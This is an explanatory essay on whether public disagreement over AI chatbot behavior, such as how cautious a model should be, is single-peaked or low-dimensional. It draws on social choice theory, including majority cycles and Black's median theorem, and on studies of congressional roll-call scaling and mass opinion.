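# Is disagreement over AI behavior low-dimensional or single-peaked in practice?

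## What would it mean for disagreement over AI behavior to be low-dimensional or single-peaked?

People disagree about which requests a chatbot should refuse, how heavily it should hedge, and whether it should take a side in a political dispute. A company that trains one model for millions of users still has to choose how it behaves. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into group decisions, shows that some patterns of disagreement are much easier to settle than others. The best-known of these is disagreement along a single line. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the examples of a parliament setting a tax rate and housemates setting a thermostat. Whether disputes over AI behavior follow this pattern is an empirical question, but "one-dimensional" has several meanings, and evidence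 for one is often not evidence for another.

Suppose a developer must set a chatbot's caution to one of three levels. At the low level, L, it answers nearly everything. At the medium level, M, it answers most sensitive questions but attaches warnings. At the high level, H, it refuses them. Each person ranks the three levels from best to worst without ties, and the list of these rankings is a preference profile. An axis is an ordering of the options along a line, and the obvious one here is L, M, H, from least to most cautious. A profile is single-peaked if there is one axis, shared by everyone, on which each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favorite in either direction.

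On the axis L, M, H, four of the six possible rankings are single-peaked. The other two put M last, so preference falls from L to M and rises again from M to H. Someone with such a ranking need not be confused, because they may prefer both a clean refusal and a plain answer to an answer buried in warnings.

In statistical models of choice, a dimension is one independent way in which people or options differ that a model needs in order to reproduce people's choices. A person's ideal point is the position they like best in a space of options. In the simplest spatial models, each option has a position, each person has an ideal point, and people prefer whichever option is closer to their ideal point.

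### A majority cycle over three settings

If 35% of people rank L over M over H, 33% rank M over H over L, and 32% rank H over L over M, then in pairwise votes L beats M with 67% (35 plus 32), M beats H with 68% (35 plus 33), and H beats L with 65% (33 plus 32). This is a majority cycle, also called a Condorcet cycle after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785. There is no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other option in pairwise majority votes. Whichever setting the developer ships, about two-thirds of people would prefer one particular alternative to it.

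Every individual ranking here is consistent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about annotators, the people who compare or rate model responses. Each annotator's preferences can be consistent while the majority preferences form a cycle.

The usual training method would hide the cycle. Developers ask annotators to pick the better of two responses, then fit a reward model to those picks that gives each response a score. Scores always form a ranking, so they can't represent a cycle. Halpern and colleagues show that, in an idealized case with unlimited comparisons where each response's score can be set independently, the standard fit ranks responses by Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers the response to a randomly drawn competitor. If the three settings come up equally often, the Borda scores are 51%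 for L, 50.5% for M and 48.5% for H. Training would then favor L, although 65% of people prefer H to L. The margin is also small enough for lying to change the result. In this example, 33% of people rank M over H over L. If some of them, amounting to 6% of all people, pretended to rank H first, H would overtake L, and they would get their second choice instead of their last.

No ordering of L, M and H makes everyone's preferences single-peaked. One of the three settings must be in the middle, and a single-peaked ranking never puts the middle option last, because anyone whose favorite is at one end prefers the middle to the far end. But H is the last choice of 35% of people, L of 33% and M of 32%, so whichever setting goes in the middle, about a third of people like it least.

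The same test applies to longer lists. A profile is not single-peaked if it contains three options each of which somebody ranks last among the three. *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* (2015) calls this a worst-diverse configuration. Passing the test on every triple is necessary but not sufficient, because another pattern, involving four options and only two people, can also keep a profile from being single-peaked. Miguel Ballester and Guillaume Haeringer proved in 2011 that a profile free of both patterns is always single-peaked.

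A chatbot can easily produce the four-option pattern. Suppose the medium setting has two versions, one that explains its warnings and one that does not. Ann ranks explained M first, then L, then unexplained M, then H. Bob ranks explained M first, then H, then unexplained M, then L. For both rankings to be single-peaked, each person's last choice must be at an end of the axis, so L and H take the ends and the two versions of M go between them. If unexplained M is next to L, Ann prefers both of its neighbors to it. If it is next to H, Bob does. So no order makes both rankings single-peaked, even though Ann and Bob disagree only about caution and agree that explanations are good. A difference in quality is enough to prevent single-peakedness even when everyone agrees on it, and language model responses often differ in quality.

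### Black's median result

If the only change to the three-setting example is that the 32% who rank H first now put M second and L last, the profile becomes single-peaked on the order L, M, H. When people are lined up by their favorite setting, the person in the middle favors M. M beats L by 65 to 35 and H by 68 to 32. L loses to both rivals, although it still has the most first choices.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that in a single-peaked profile with an odd number of voters, the median voter's favorite is the Condorcet winner. Elkind and colleagues give a short proof. The median voter, and everyone whose favorite is at the same place or further right, prefers the median favorite to any option on its left, and together they are more than half of the voters. The same argument in reverse covers options on the right. With an even number of voters, the two middle voters may have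 different favorites, and then no option can beat either favorite, or any option between them, by a majority.

Single-peaked preferences also rule out cycles further down the majority ranking, because any two majorities share at least one member. In the cycle above, 67% prefer L to M and 65% prefer H to L, so at least 32% hold both preferences. These people rank H over L over M, which puts the middle option last, and single-peaked preferences don't allow that. Every cycle over three options produces a voter who ranks the middle option last, however the options are ordered on the axis.

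People who can influence how a model is trained may misreport their preferences to pull it their way, as Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists vulnerability to manipulation among the defects that reward training inherits from voting. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that, with three or more options and no limit on how people may rank them, a strategyproof rule that picks a single winner and lets every option win under some set of rankings must be a dictatorship. This impossibility disappears when preferences are single-peaked on an agreed axis. If everyone reports a favorite and the median report wins, a person whose favorite lies to the left of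 the median can move the outcome only by reporting something to the right of it, which moves the outcome further from their favorite. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that, for single-peaked preferences, among rules that treat voters alike and never pick an option that everyone likes less than some other, the strategyproof ones are exactly those that take the median of the $n$ reported favorites and $n-1$ fixed "phantom" votes. If all the phantoms are at H, for instance, the most cautious report wins. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining human feedback, presents Moulin's scheme as one way around the impossibility theorems.

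It is debatable how much strategyproofness depends on single-peaked preferences. In *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains*, Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026) define a family of "extreme rules" for options arranged on a tree (a line is the simplest case) and prove that all of these rules are strategyproof only when preferences are single-peaked on that tree. But other rules are strategyproof without single-peaked preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues find two such rules by assuming that each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features of the responses. One draws a participant at random and follows that person's preferences. The other takes a separate vote on each choice between two responses that the deployed model will face. So a failure of single-peakedness would rule out the median rule and its relatives, but honest reporting could still be achieved with a lottery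 or a stronger assumption about what people care about.

### Few dimensions, single peaks, a shared axis, no cycles

Someone who calls a disagreement one-dimensional may mean that a model with few dimensions reproduces people's choices, that each person's preferences have one peak, that everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same axis, or that majority preferences do not cycle. These are different claims, and testing them requires different data.

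A single peak means very little without a shared axis, because any one ranking is single-peaked on some axis. We can build such an axis by starting with the favorite and adding each next-ranked option to either end of the line, which gives $2^{m-1}$ suitable axes for $m$ options. The 32% who rank H over L over M have a valley on the axis L, M, H but a peak on the axis M, L, H. We could therefore describe the cycle in two ways. Perhaps everyone places the settings on the same axis and about a third of people prefer both extremes to the middle, or perhaps everyone has a single peak and about a third of people use a different axis. We can't tell which is right from the rankings alone. We would need an axis from another source, such as the measured refusal rate at each setting.

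A shared axis, by contrast, is a strong restriction, and it gets stronger as the number of options grows. Of the $m!$ possible rankings of $m$ options, only $2^{m-1}$ are single-peaked on a given axis. That is 4 of 6 with three options, 16 of 120 with five, and 512 of 3,628,800 with ten. If people compare only three responses to a prompt, many of their rankings will look single-peaked by chance.

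Black's argument shows that single-peaked preferences on a shared axis rule out cycles, but the absence of a cycle doesn't show that preferences are single-peaked. If the three rankings in the cycle instead have shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, L beats M with 80%, M beats H with 80%, and L beats H with 60%, so there is no cycle. The profile is still not single-peaked, because each setting is still somebody's last choice. Single-peakedness depends only on which rankings occur, while majorities depend on how many people hold them. One careless annotator in a sample of ten thousand can therefore break single-peakedness without changing any majority result, which is why empirical work usually measures how far a profile is from being single-peaked.

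Some weaker structures also rule out cycles, whatever share of people holds each ranking. Amartya Sen's value restriction, from 1966, requires that any three options include one that nobody ranks first among the three, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked profiles always satisfy the version about last place. In the real elections of *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), value restriction was more common than single-peakedness. Another structure, which social choice theorists call single-crossing, puts the people on a line instead of the options. Suppose 35% rank L over M over H, 33% rank H over L over M, and 32% rank H over M over L. Going through the groups in that order, opinion on each pair of settings flips at most once, so the profile is single-crossing. H beats both other settings with 65%, and L beats M with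 68%, so there is no cycle. These people differ along one dimension in a clear sense, but each setting is again the last choice of one group, so no axis gives everybody a peak.

The absence of cycles also protects less well against lying than single-peaked preferences do. Elkind and colleagues prove that electing the Condorcet winner is strategyproof as long as every profile that people might report has one. But even when people's true preferences contain no cycle, a false report can create one. In the single-peaked version of the example, M wins and 32% of people favor H. If people making up just over 15 of those 32 percentage points claimed to rank L above M, the old cycle would return, and whether the lie helped them would depend on how the rule breaks cycles. The median rule uses only people's favorites, so they gain nothing by misreporting the rest of their ranking.

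If people and options can be placed on a single line so that everyone prefers the nearer of any two options, the profile is both single-peaked and single-crossing. With a second dimension, neither property is guaranteed, even when everyone has exactly one ideal point. Elkind and colleagues show this with a drawing of three voters and three options on a plane, and the chatbot settings can illustrate it too. Suppose that "caution" combines how often the chatbot refuses with how many warnings it attaches to the answers it does give. On arbitrary scales for refusals and warnings, in that order, put L at (0, 0), M at (2, 3) and H at (4, 0). M then refuses a moderate amount and warns a lot, while H refuses often but otherwise answers without warnings.

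| Share | Ideal point (refusals, warnings) | Distance to L | Distance to M | Distance to H | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 2.8 | 4.1 | L, M, H |
| 33% | (3, 2) | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | M, H, L |
| 32% | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | H, L, M |

These rankings are the same as those in the original cycle. Everyone agrees on where the settings lie and wants the nearest one, yet majority preferences still form a cycle.

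We can also learn almost nothing from finding that two or three dimensions are enough. Elkind and colleagues note that $m-1$ dimensions can exactly reproduce any profile over $m$ options, so two dimensions can fit any set of rankings of three settings. The finding is informative only when there are far more options than dimensions.

One dimension is a much stronger claim, yet majorities can still cycle when the one-dimensional fit is good but imperfect. Suppose a model places the cyclic profile on the line L, M, H. It can put the 35% near L and the 33% between M and H, and predict all their pairwise choices correctly. It has to put the 32% at the H end, where it predicts that they rank H over M over L, which is wrong only on L against M. The model therefore predicts about 89% of all pairwise choices correctly, compared with 67% from guessing the majority's side each time. That is an excellent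 one-dimensional fit by the usual standards, but the majorities cycle because the 32% prefer L to M, the one choice the model gets wrong.

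## Why do one or two dimensions explain most votes in legislatures?

Legislatures are the best-documented case of disagreement that falls mostly along one dimension. Members of the US Congress vote on farm subsidies, treaties, judges and taxes, yet a member's position on a single left–right scale alone predicts more than four-fifths of these votes. Whether we should expect the same of disputes about AI depends partly on why it happens in Congress. Members' opinions may differ mostly along this one scale, or parties may lead members to vote as if their opinions did.

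Most of the evidence comes from NOMINATE (short for Nominal Three-Step Estimation), a scaling method that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. It uses only the record of who voted yes and who voted no to estimate positions for the legislators and for the outcomes they were choosing between.

### How NOMINATE places legislators and votes

NOMINATE is a spatial model, so it gives each legislator an ideal point and assumes that the legislator likes outcomes less the further they are from that point. *NOMINATE and American Political History* (Everson, Valelly and Wiseman) uses the example of a legislator whose ideal defense budget is $300 billion. Each roll call (a recorded vote) has two points, one for the outcome if the measure passes and one for the outcome if it fails, and legislators tend to vote for the nearer one.

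We can infer legislators' positions from their votes. Suppose A votes yes on two bills, B votes yes only on the first, and C votes no on both. If we place them on a line in the order A, B, C, a point between B and C divides the yes votes from the no votes on the first bill, and a point between A and B does the same for the second. If D joins them and votes no on the first bill and yes on the second, the four members have four different voting records. But two points divide a line into only three segments, so no arrangement on a line fits all four members. On a plane, two crossing lines make four regions, one for each voting record.

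Real legislators are less tidy, so the model deals in probabilities. In the version that Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, applied to two centuries of votes, an outcome at distance $d$ from a legislator's ideal point has utility

$$u = \beta e^{-d^2/8},$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly position governs votes compared with everything the model leaves out. The probability of a yes vote is

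$$\frac{e^{u_{yes}}}{e^{u_{yes}} + e^{u_{no}}}.$$

If $\beta = 15$, the yes outcome is at −0.4 and the no outcome is at 0.4, a legislator at −0.5 votes yes with a probability of about 81%, one at −0.1 with 57%, and one at 0 with 50%. The point 0 is the cutting point. In two dimensions it becomes a cutting line, which is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between the two outcomes. The model predicts yes for everybody on one side of the line and no for everybody on the other, and most of its mistakes should be close to the line.

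Nobody knows these positions in advance, so the program starts with rough positions for the legislators from a simpler scaling method. It then adjusts the outcomes, the legislators and $\beta$ in turn, each time in the direction that makes the actual votes more probable. Everson and colleagues compare this to finding the highest point in a bumpy field by always stepping uphill. The program doesn't use party labels or determine the number of dimensions. Researchers fit the model with one dimension, then with two, and judge whether the improvement justifies the second dimension.

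### How many votes the positions get right

Poole and Rosenthal used over 10 million individual choices from nearly every recorded vote from 1789 to 1985, leaving out votes where the losing side had less than 2.5%. When they let each member's position drift at a steady rate over a career, one dimension correctly classified 83.0% of choices in the House and 81.3% in the Senate. A second dimension raised these shares to 85.2% and 84.5%. A third improved the Senate figure by only one point and required 77,479 extra parameters.

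These percentages look better than they are, because many votes are lopsided. Someone who knew only which side won each vote, and guessed that every member had voted with it, would be right about two-thirds of the time. Political scientists therefore report the proportional reduction in error, or PRE:

$$\text{PRE} = 1 - \frac{\text{the model's errors}}{\text{votes on the losing side}}$$

Suppose a bill passes the Senate by 60 to 40 and the model puts 10 senators on the wrong side of the cutting line. Guessing that every senator voted with the majority would produce 40 errors, so the proportional reduction in error (PRE) is 1 − 10/40, or 0.75. If the bill had passed by 90 to 10, the same 10 errors would give a PRE of zero, even though the model classified 90% of senators correctly. For the House from 1789 to 1985, one dimension gives a PRE of about 0.5, which means it removes about half of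 the errors made by guessing the majority, and two dimensions give about 0.56.

The fit has improved since then. Voteview's *Current Versus Past DW-NOMINATE Scores* (2015), from the project that publishes the scores, describes the latest Congresses at that time as nearly unidimensional, with at least 90% of choices classified correctly. If guessing that every member voted with the majority was still right two-thirds of the time, the PRE was at least 0.7.

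Poole and Rosenthal found that the spatial model fit votes poorly between 1815 and 1825, after the Federalist party collapsed, and again in the early 1850s, when the Whigs were breaking up over slavery. In the House of 1851–52, one dimension classified only 70.2% of choices correctly, and four dimensions only 78%. Because the fit stayed poor even with more dimensions, they concluded that voting is either low-dimensional or, in spatial terms, chaotic.

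### The civil rights dimension and its disappearance

According to Voteview's *About the project*, the second dimension has at various times captured differences within the major parties over slavery, currency, nativism, civil rights and lifestyle issues. It was most useful between about 1939 and 1970, when Southern Democrats often voted with their party on economic questions and against its northern members on race. Everson and colleagues plot a 1937 House vote on an amendment that would have removed an anti-lynching bill's fines for counties where lynchings took place. The cutting line is close to horizontal, with almost all the Southern Democrats above it and most other members below. According to Poole and Rosenthal, the Senate's vote on final passage of the Civil Rights Act in 1964 also split almost purely along the second dimension.

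Their figures for civil rights votes in the House show how much the second dimension added, and how quickly it stopped adding anything.

| House | Civil rights votes | Correct, one dimension | Correct, two dimensions | PRE, one dimension | PRE, two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 6 | 70% | 92% | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| 1963–64 | 7 | 77% | 94% | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 1969–70 | 8 | 85% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
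| 1971–72 | 22 | 80% | 84% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1977–78 | 6 | 81% | 81% | 0.56 | 0.58 |

In 1957–58, a member's left–right position did not help predict votes on civil rights. Twenty years later, it predicted them almost as well as both dimensions together. Most rows are based on only a handful of roll calls, but the change is too large for that to explain it.

An overall average can hide a conflict this serious. Civil rights votes were a small share of the total, so a dimension that mattered enormously for them raised the figure for all votes by only two or three points. One dimension can therefore fit the votes well overall and still fail completely on a few questions.

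Civil rights stayed on the agenda in the 1970s, but the issue came to divide Democrats from Republicans rather than Democrats from each other, and votes on it began to split legislators the same way as votes on taxes. The same later happened with abortion. The political scientist Frances Lee argued in 2009 that any issue on which the parties take opposing stands will end up on the first dimension, whether or not it has ideological content.

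### Could one dimension fit by accident?

Koford (1989), in *Dimensions in Congressional Voting*, objected that a one-dimensional model will do quite well even on votes that are not one-dimensional, because a single line helps with any vote whose cutting line is not exactly parallel to it. Using several null models in which votes do not follow one dimension, Koford calculated that one dimension would still classify 66% to 75% of votes correctly. Only success above that level is evidence that votes are one-dimensional. If one dimension classifies 83% of votes correctly, it achieves 50% of the possible improvement over a null model that gets 66% right, (83 − 66)/(100 − 66), and 32% of the possible improvement over one that gets 75% right. When Koford rescaled several published studies this way, the score for one dimension fell to between 25% and 50%, and second and third dimensions became important.

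Poole and Rosenthal replied in two ways. First, they tested each dimension alone. Across 99 Houses, the first dimension classified an average of 84.3% of choices correctly and the second 70.8%, only four points better than guessing the majority. If the two were equally important, the second should sometimes have classified more choices correctly than the first, but in the House it never did.

They also replied with their own benchmark, which assumed that legislators were spread evenly over a disc, with two equally important dimensions and no voting errors. One dimension would then classify 78.9% of choices correctly, uncomfortably close to the 80% that their simplest one-dimensional model achieved in practice. But real voting contains errors, since even the two-dimensional model misclassified 16.5% of choices. Adding that error rate lowers the benchmark to 69.4%, well below the actual 80%.

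This argument is strong against the suggestion that Congress has two or more equally important dimensions, but weaker against the possibility of one large dimension and several small ones. It also depends on legislators being spread evenly, when real legislators form two clusters.

### Parties can make many issues look like one

Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, studied how those clusters affect the estimates. They simulated 3,600 legislatures, each with 101 members in two parties, and gave the members opinions on one to 20 unrelated issues. The parties differed on at most four issues, by an average of zero to seven within-party standard deviations. Members then voted on 525 random proposals, usually for the outcome nearer their own opinions, and the researchers ran NOMINATE on the votes.

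With no gap between the parties, one or two dimensions fitted well only when there were few issues, as they should. When the gap was three standard deviations, one dimension fitted about as well as it does in the real Senate, whether members had opinions on one issue, seven or 15. The fit was noticeably worse in some runs where the parties differed on a single issue. Otherwise, a party gap on a handful of issues was enough for one dimension to fit well, however many other issues there were.

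Each simulated proposal changes policy on every issue at once, so almost every vote touches the issues that divide the parties. If the simulated members had voted on one issue at a time, many votes would have had nothing to do with party, and the illusion would presumably have been weaker. Congress votes on both omnibus bills and narrow amendments.

NOMINATE fitted well in the middle of the twentieth century, when the parties were much closer together than they are now, but they may still have been far enough apart to affect the results. Aldrich and colleagues estimate that even the Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarized since the war, had a gap between the parties equivalent to three or four standard deviations in their simulations. Everson and colleagues defend NOMINATE on the grounds that its scores correlate closely with those from rival scaling methods. That doesn't help much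 here, because party clusters could distort the scores from all of these methods in the same way. Aldrich and colleagues got several of the same results with principal component analysis, a much simpler technique.

The simulations also suggested scaling each party separately as a remedy. Within a party the gap disappears, and in the simulated data the fit again depended on the true number of issues. Aldrich and colleagues applied this method to the Senate from 1945 to 2010. When all senators were scaled together, the fit of a single dimension rose sharply over the period. Within each party, they found no trend toward fewer dimensions and perhaps a slight trend toward more.

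The paper acknowledges another possible explanation for the poor fit within parties. If party accounts for all the structure in voting and the rest is random, votes within a party will also look many-dimensional, because random variation doesn't follow a few dimensions. The paper considers this unlikely, since members keep fairly consistent positions within their own parties over the years. Still, the poor fit is weaker evidence of many real dimensions than it first appears, because part of it may be noise.

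Evidence from assemblies with weak parties also suggests that parties produce much of the low-dimensional pattern in votes. Jeffery Jenkins studied the Confederate Congress, which had no strong parties, and found that voting lost both its low-dimensional structure and its stability. Other researchers have reported similar results for US state legislatures without strong two-party systems. These cases make it risky to assume that views would still fall along a line among people with no party leaders to answer to, including ordinary citizens.

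### More dimensions within single bills

Researchers usually pool all the votes of a two-year Congress before scaling them. In *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl (2016) instead scaled votes from 1955 to 2008 separately by bill and by policy area, and measured how much each added dimension reduced the remaining errors. They found that voting on most major bills had more than one dimension in both chambers. The more votes they pooled, the fewer dimensions they found and the more the liberal–conservative one dominated.

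Pooling votes on many issues could make one or two dimensions explain most of them. A farm bill may split members by crop, and a highway bill may split them by region. Each of these splits affects only a few votes, so no single extra dimension explains much of the whole record, while left–right position helps explain almost every vote at least a little.

Poole and Rosenthal had already raised a problem with this kind of analysis in 1990. Dividing the votes into small groups leaves less data for estimating each set of positions, and the additional dimensions may fit only noise. They had tried it on the 1,540 votes of the 1977–78 House, scaling four groups of issues separately. The distances between members in government management, social welfare and a miscellaneous group correlated with each other at about 0.9. Those in foreign and defense policy correlated with the others at 0.7 to 0.8.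 They concluded that the four groups reflected closely related versions of one conflict.

The two findings are compatible, because each of Poole and Rosenthal's groups contained more than 200 votes and could still have averaged away what was peculiar to individual bills. A median rule would have to work on individual bills, since an assembly decides one bill at a time. Small additional dimensions also matter. Aldrich and colleagues cite a 1973 result by Gerald Kramer, which implies that even a tiny departure from a single dimension is generally enough to eliminate the median that many theories of Congress rely on.

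### What a yes-or-no vote leaves out

Roll calls are much weaker evidence about whether legislators have single-peaked preferences than about the number of dimensions, because NOMINATE assumes single-peaked preferences. It also has little chance of detecting exceptions, since a vote between two outcomes never reveals a legislator's full ranking.

Suppose the Senate is considering a modest bill, a stronger version of it, and keeping current law. The natural order of these options is current law, the modest bill, then the strong bill. Two senators both like the strong bill best. One ranks the modest bill second, which makes her ranking single-peaked. The other ranks the modest bill last because he would rather keep current law than pass it, so his ranking isn't single-peaked. The Senate first votes on whether to strengthen the bill, then on whether to pass it. If the strong version wins the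 first vote, both senators vote for it both times, and their voting records are identical.

The two senators vote differently only if the modest version wins and goes up against current law. The second senator then votes no, along with conservatives who think even the modest bill goes too far. But a senator with single-peaked preferences might also vote no, hoping that defeat will bring the stronger bill back, so we can't tell from the vote alone whether a senator's preferences are single-peaked.

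Members from both ends sometimes vote together against the middle. A one-dimensional model can't represent this with a cutting line, because it predicts that everyone on the same side of the line votes the same way. It has to count some of these votes as errors or move the members who cast them. *Realtime NOMINATE Ideology and Related Data* (Lewis, Poole and colleagues, 2026) links to an article explaining why, as of June 2019, NOMINATE rated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, one of the most left-wing Democrats in the House, as a moderate. Voting against her party from the left would have this effect, because voting records don't distinguish it from voting against the party from the right. A model with a second dimension can move such members along that dimension instead. *$\ell_0$-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) reports that a second dimension partly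 absorbed protest votes in this way in the Congresses of 2019–20 and 2021–22.

The number of dimensions can therefore depend on how a model represents a vote. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives each bill a single location and makes members less likely to vote yes the further they are from it, so members at both ends can oppose a bill in the middle. It compares this model with a standard one on 1,225 votes from the House of 2023–24. The House looked almost one-dimensional in the standard model, where members' positions had a standard deviation of 0.75 on the first dimension and 0.18 on the second. In the new model, the second dimension had a standard deviation of 0.69 and separated the Freedom Caucus from other Republicans and the progressive "Squad" from other Democrats, which made the House look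 clearly two-dimensional. The two models predicted votes about equally well, so predictive accuracy barely favors either one.

Majority cycles are also hard to detect in roll calls. Two votes on three options leave one pair untested. If a modest bill beats a strong one and then loses to current law, nobody finds out whether a majority would have preferred the strong bill to current law, which would complete a cycle. Party leaders and committees also influence which questions reach the floor, and Congress settles much of its business by voice vote or unanimous consent, without recording how anyone voted. Testing whether people's preferences are single-peaked requires data in which the same people rank three or more options.

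## Do ordinary citizens' opinions line up the way legislators' votes do?

If we know how a member of Congress votes on taxes, we can usually guess how they vote on guns. The same kind of guess about an ordinary citizen's opinions is wrong much more often. Political scientists have known this for sixty years, and have mostly argued since then about how much of the disorder in citizens' opinions is real and how much comes from the surveys that measure them.

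In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) used "constraint" to mean how well we can predict a person's other opinions from one we already know. For example, we might expect someone who opposes expanding Social Security to oppose steeply progressive taxes too. Converse asked similar questions of candidates for Congress in 1958 and a national sample of voters, then measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated, with 0 meaning no association and 1 a perfect one.

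| Pairs of opinions | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| One domestic and one foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The candidates' views on a domestic and a foreign issue were about as strongly correlated as the public's views on two domestic issues. Converse found that party preference, which strongly shapes votes in Congress, predicted voters' opinions only very weakly.

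Weak correlations across a population could hide people with coherent but unusual belief systems. If so, they should at least give the same answers when asked again. Converse's team interviewed the same people several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only 13 in 20 took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from random answers. Converse put the figure for members of Congress at about 18 in 20, but he guessed this from their voting records, not from repeated interviews.

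In the third round of interviews, people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their second answers should have been the better predictor. Converse concluded that some people had fixed opinions and nearly everyone else was answering at random. If he was right, 13 in 20 matching answers would mean that only about 30% of people had a real opinion on a typical question, since the other 70% would match their own earlier answer half the time by chance. Answers to one question, on the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power, fitted this explanation almost perfectly, but answers to the other questions fitted it less well.

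### How much of the disorder is noise?

Christopher Achen pointed out in 1975 that unstable answers could also come from stable opinions that surveys measure badly. If everyone has a fixed opinion but reports it with random error, a person's first answer will again predict their third as accurately as their second answer does.

Random errors push some answers to the left and others to the right, so they tend to cancel in an average. *The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) therefore averaged each person's answers to many questions on a broad subject such as economic policy or moral issues. The averages were much more stable than single answers, and with enough questions they were nearly as stable as party identification. *Static stability and evolving constraint* also found surprisingly stable preferences in surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s that each interviewed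 the same people more than once, and it found that ideological thinking rose over the period. Converse's figures from the 1950s probably understate how organized American opinion is today.

But averaging removes sincere opinions as well as errors. If someone is conservative on most economic questions but wants the government to run the railways, an average of 20 economic questions will hide that opinion. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) therefore describe the finding as one about stable opinions in broad "issue domains", which is a weaker claim than saying that opinions on each issue are stable or structured.

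We can separate noise from sincere exceptions by asking the same people the same detailed questions twice. *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (Broockman 2015) did this with about 500 Americans, roughly two months apart. Answers on the same issue had an average correlation of 0.56 across the two surveys, while answers on different issues averaged only 0.13. If people's opinions all came from one ideology hidden by noise, the noise should have weakened both correlations to a similar degree. The gap is evidence that people have lasting views on particular issues that their other views don't predict.

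Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, used the same data to estimate how large each part is. Their model treats the opinion that person $i$ expresses on issue $j$ in survey $t$ as a sum of three terms:

$$y_{ijt} = \beta_j\theta_i + \nu_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the person's position on a single ideological dimension, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly that position affects opinion on the issue. The term $\nu_{ij}$ is the part of their opinion that ideology doesn't explain and that stays the same in both surveys, and $\epsilon_{ijt}$ is whatever changes between them. On average across the issues, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation, stable but idiosyncratic views for 42%, and instability for 45% (the total is 101% because of rounding).

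If we discard the unstable part, one dimension still explains only about a quarter of what remains (14 out of 56). So there is a lot of noise, but removing it would not make citizens' opinions line up the way legislators' votes do. The unstable part may also include some real changes of mind, which two surveys are too few to distinguish from error.

These shares also show why averages over many questions look so orderly. Suppose ideology accounts for 14% of the variation in every answer, always pushing in the same direction, and the other 86% is unrelated from one question to the next. Averaging 20 answers shrinks the unrelated part to a twentieth, from 86 to 4.3, but leaves the ideological part at 14. Ideology then accounts for 77% of the variation in the averages, though still only 14% of the variation in any one answer.

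Broockman also gave the issue questions to a group of state legislators. On the questions both groups answered, Lauderdale and colleagues estimate that one dimension explains 55% of the variation among legislators and 15% among citizens. The legislators were a convenience sample, but the gap is large. Roll calls look so one-dimensional partly because party leaders decide what reaches a vote. That can't explain this gap, because both groups answered a survey.

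Ideology explained 23% of the variation among people who knew more about politics than the median respondent, and 12% among the rest. It also explained views on some subjects much better than others. Views on Medicare, taxes, Social Security and health care fitted the single dimension best. Views on immigration and marijuana were fairly stable but almost impossible to predict from a person's other views, and views on unions were unstable and unpredictable.

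### People who look moderate on average

Good Authority's *The real extremists are American voters, not politicians* describes an imaginary uncle who wants to nationalize health care and jail gay people. On a left–right scale these opinions cancel out, so the uncle scores as a moderate. A legislator with mildly conservative views on every subject can score as an extremist, because yes-or-no questions record which side someone takes, not how far they would go.

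Broockman gave people a left–right score based on 21 yes-or-no questions, then compared it with their answers on 12 other issues, each with seven options ranging from far left to far right. People with scores in the middle were no more likely to choose moderate policies than people with scores at the ends.

A further problem for a median rule is that the median voter's overall left–right score does not always show what most people want on individual questions. Suppose five voters answer five yes-or-no questions. Each voter gives the liberal answer to three of them, and each question gets the liberal answer from three voters. All five voters then have the same score, just to the liberal side of the middle. But a majority wants the liberal policy on every question, so a representative who follows the majority each time looks further left than everyone they represent.

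Most people with middling scores may really be moderate. Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, point out that someone in the middle of the left–right line would oppose both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15 an hour, so a single position on the line predicts one liberal answer and one conservative one. Using surveys of about 285,000 Americans from 2010 to 2018, each with at least 20 policy questions, they compared three descriptions of each person's answers: a position on the line, genuine opinions that don't follow the line, and random guessing. They estimated that the line best described 72.8% of people, genuine opinions off the line 20.7%, and guessing 6.5%.

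When the other two groups were excluded, people in the middle of the line held fewer extreme positions than liberals or conservatives, contrary to Broockman's result. The results may differ partly because the studies defined "extreme" differently. Fowler and colleagues counted a position as extreme if fewer than 35% of respondents held it, whereas Broockman's extreme options went beyond what most politicians in either party supported.

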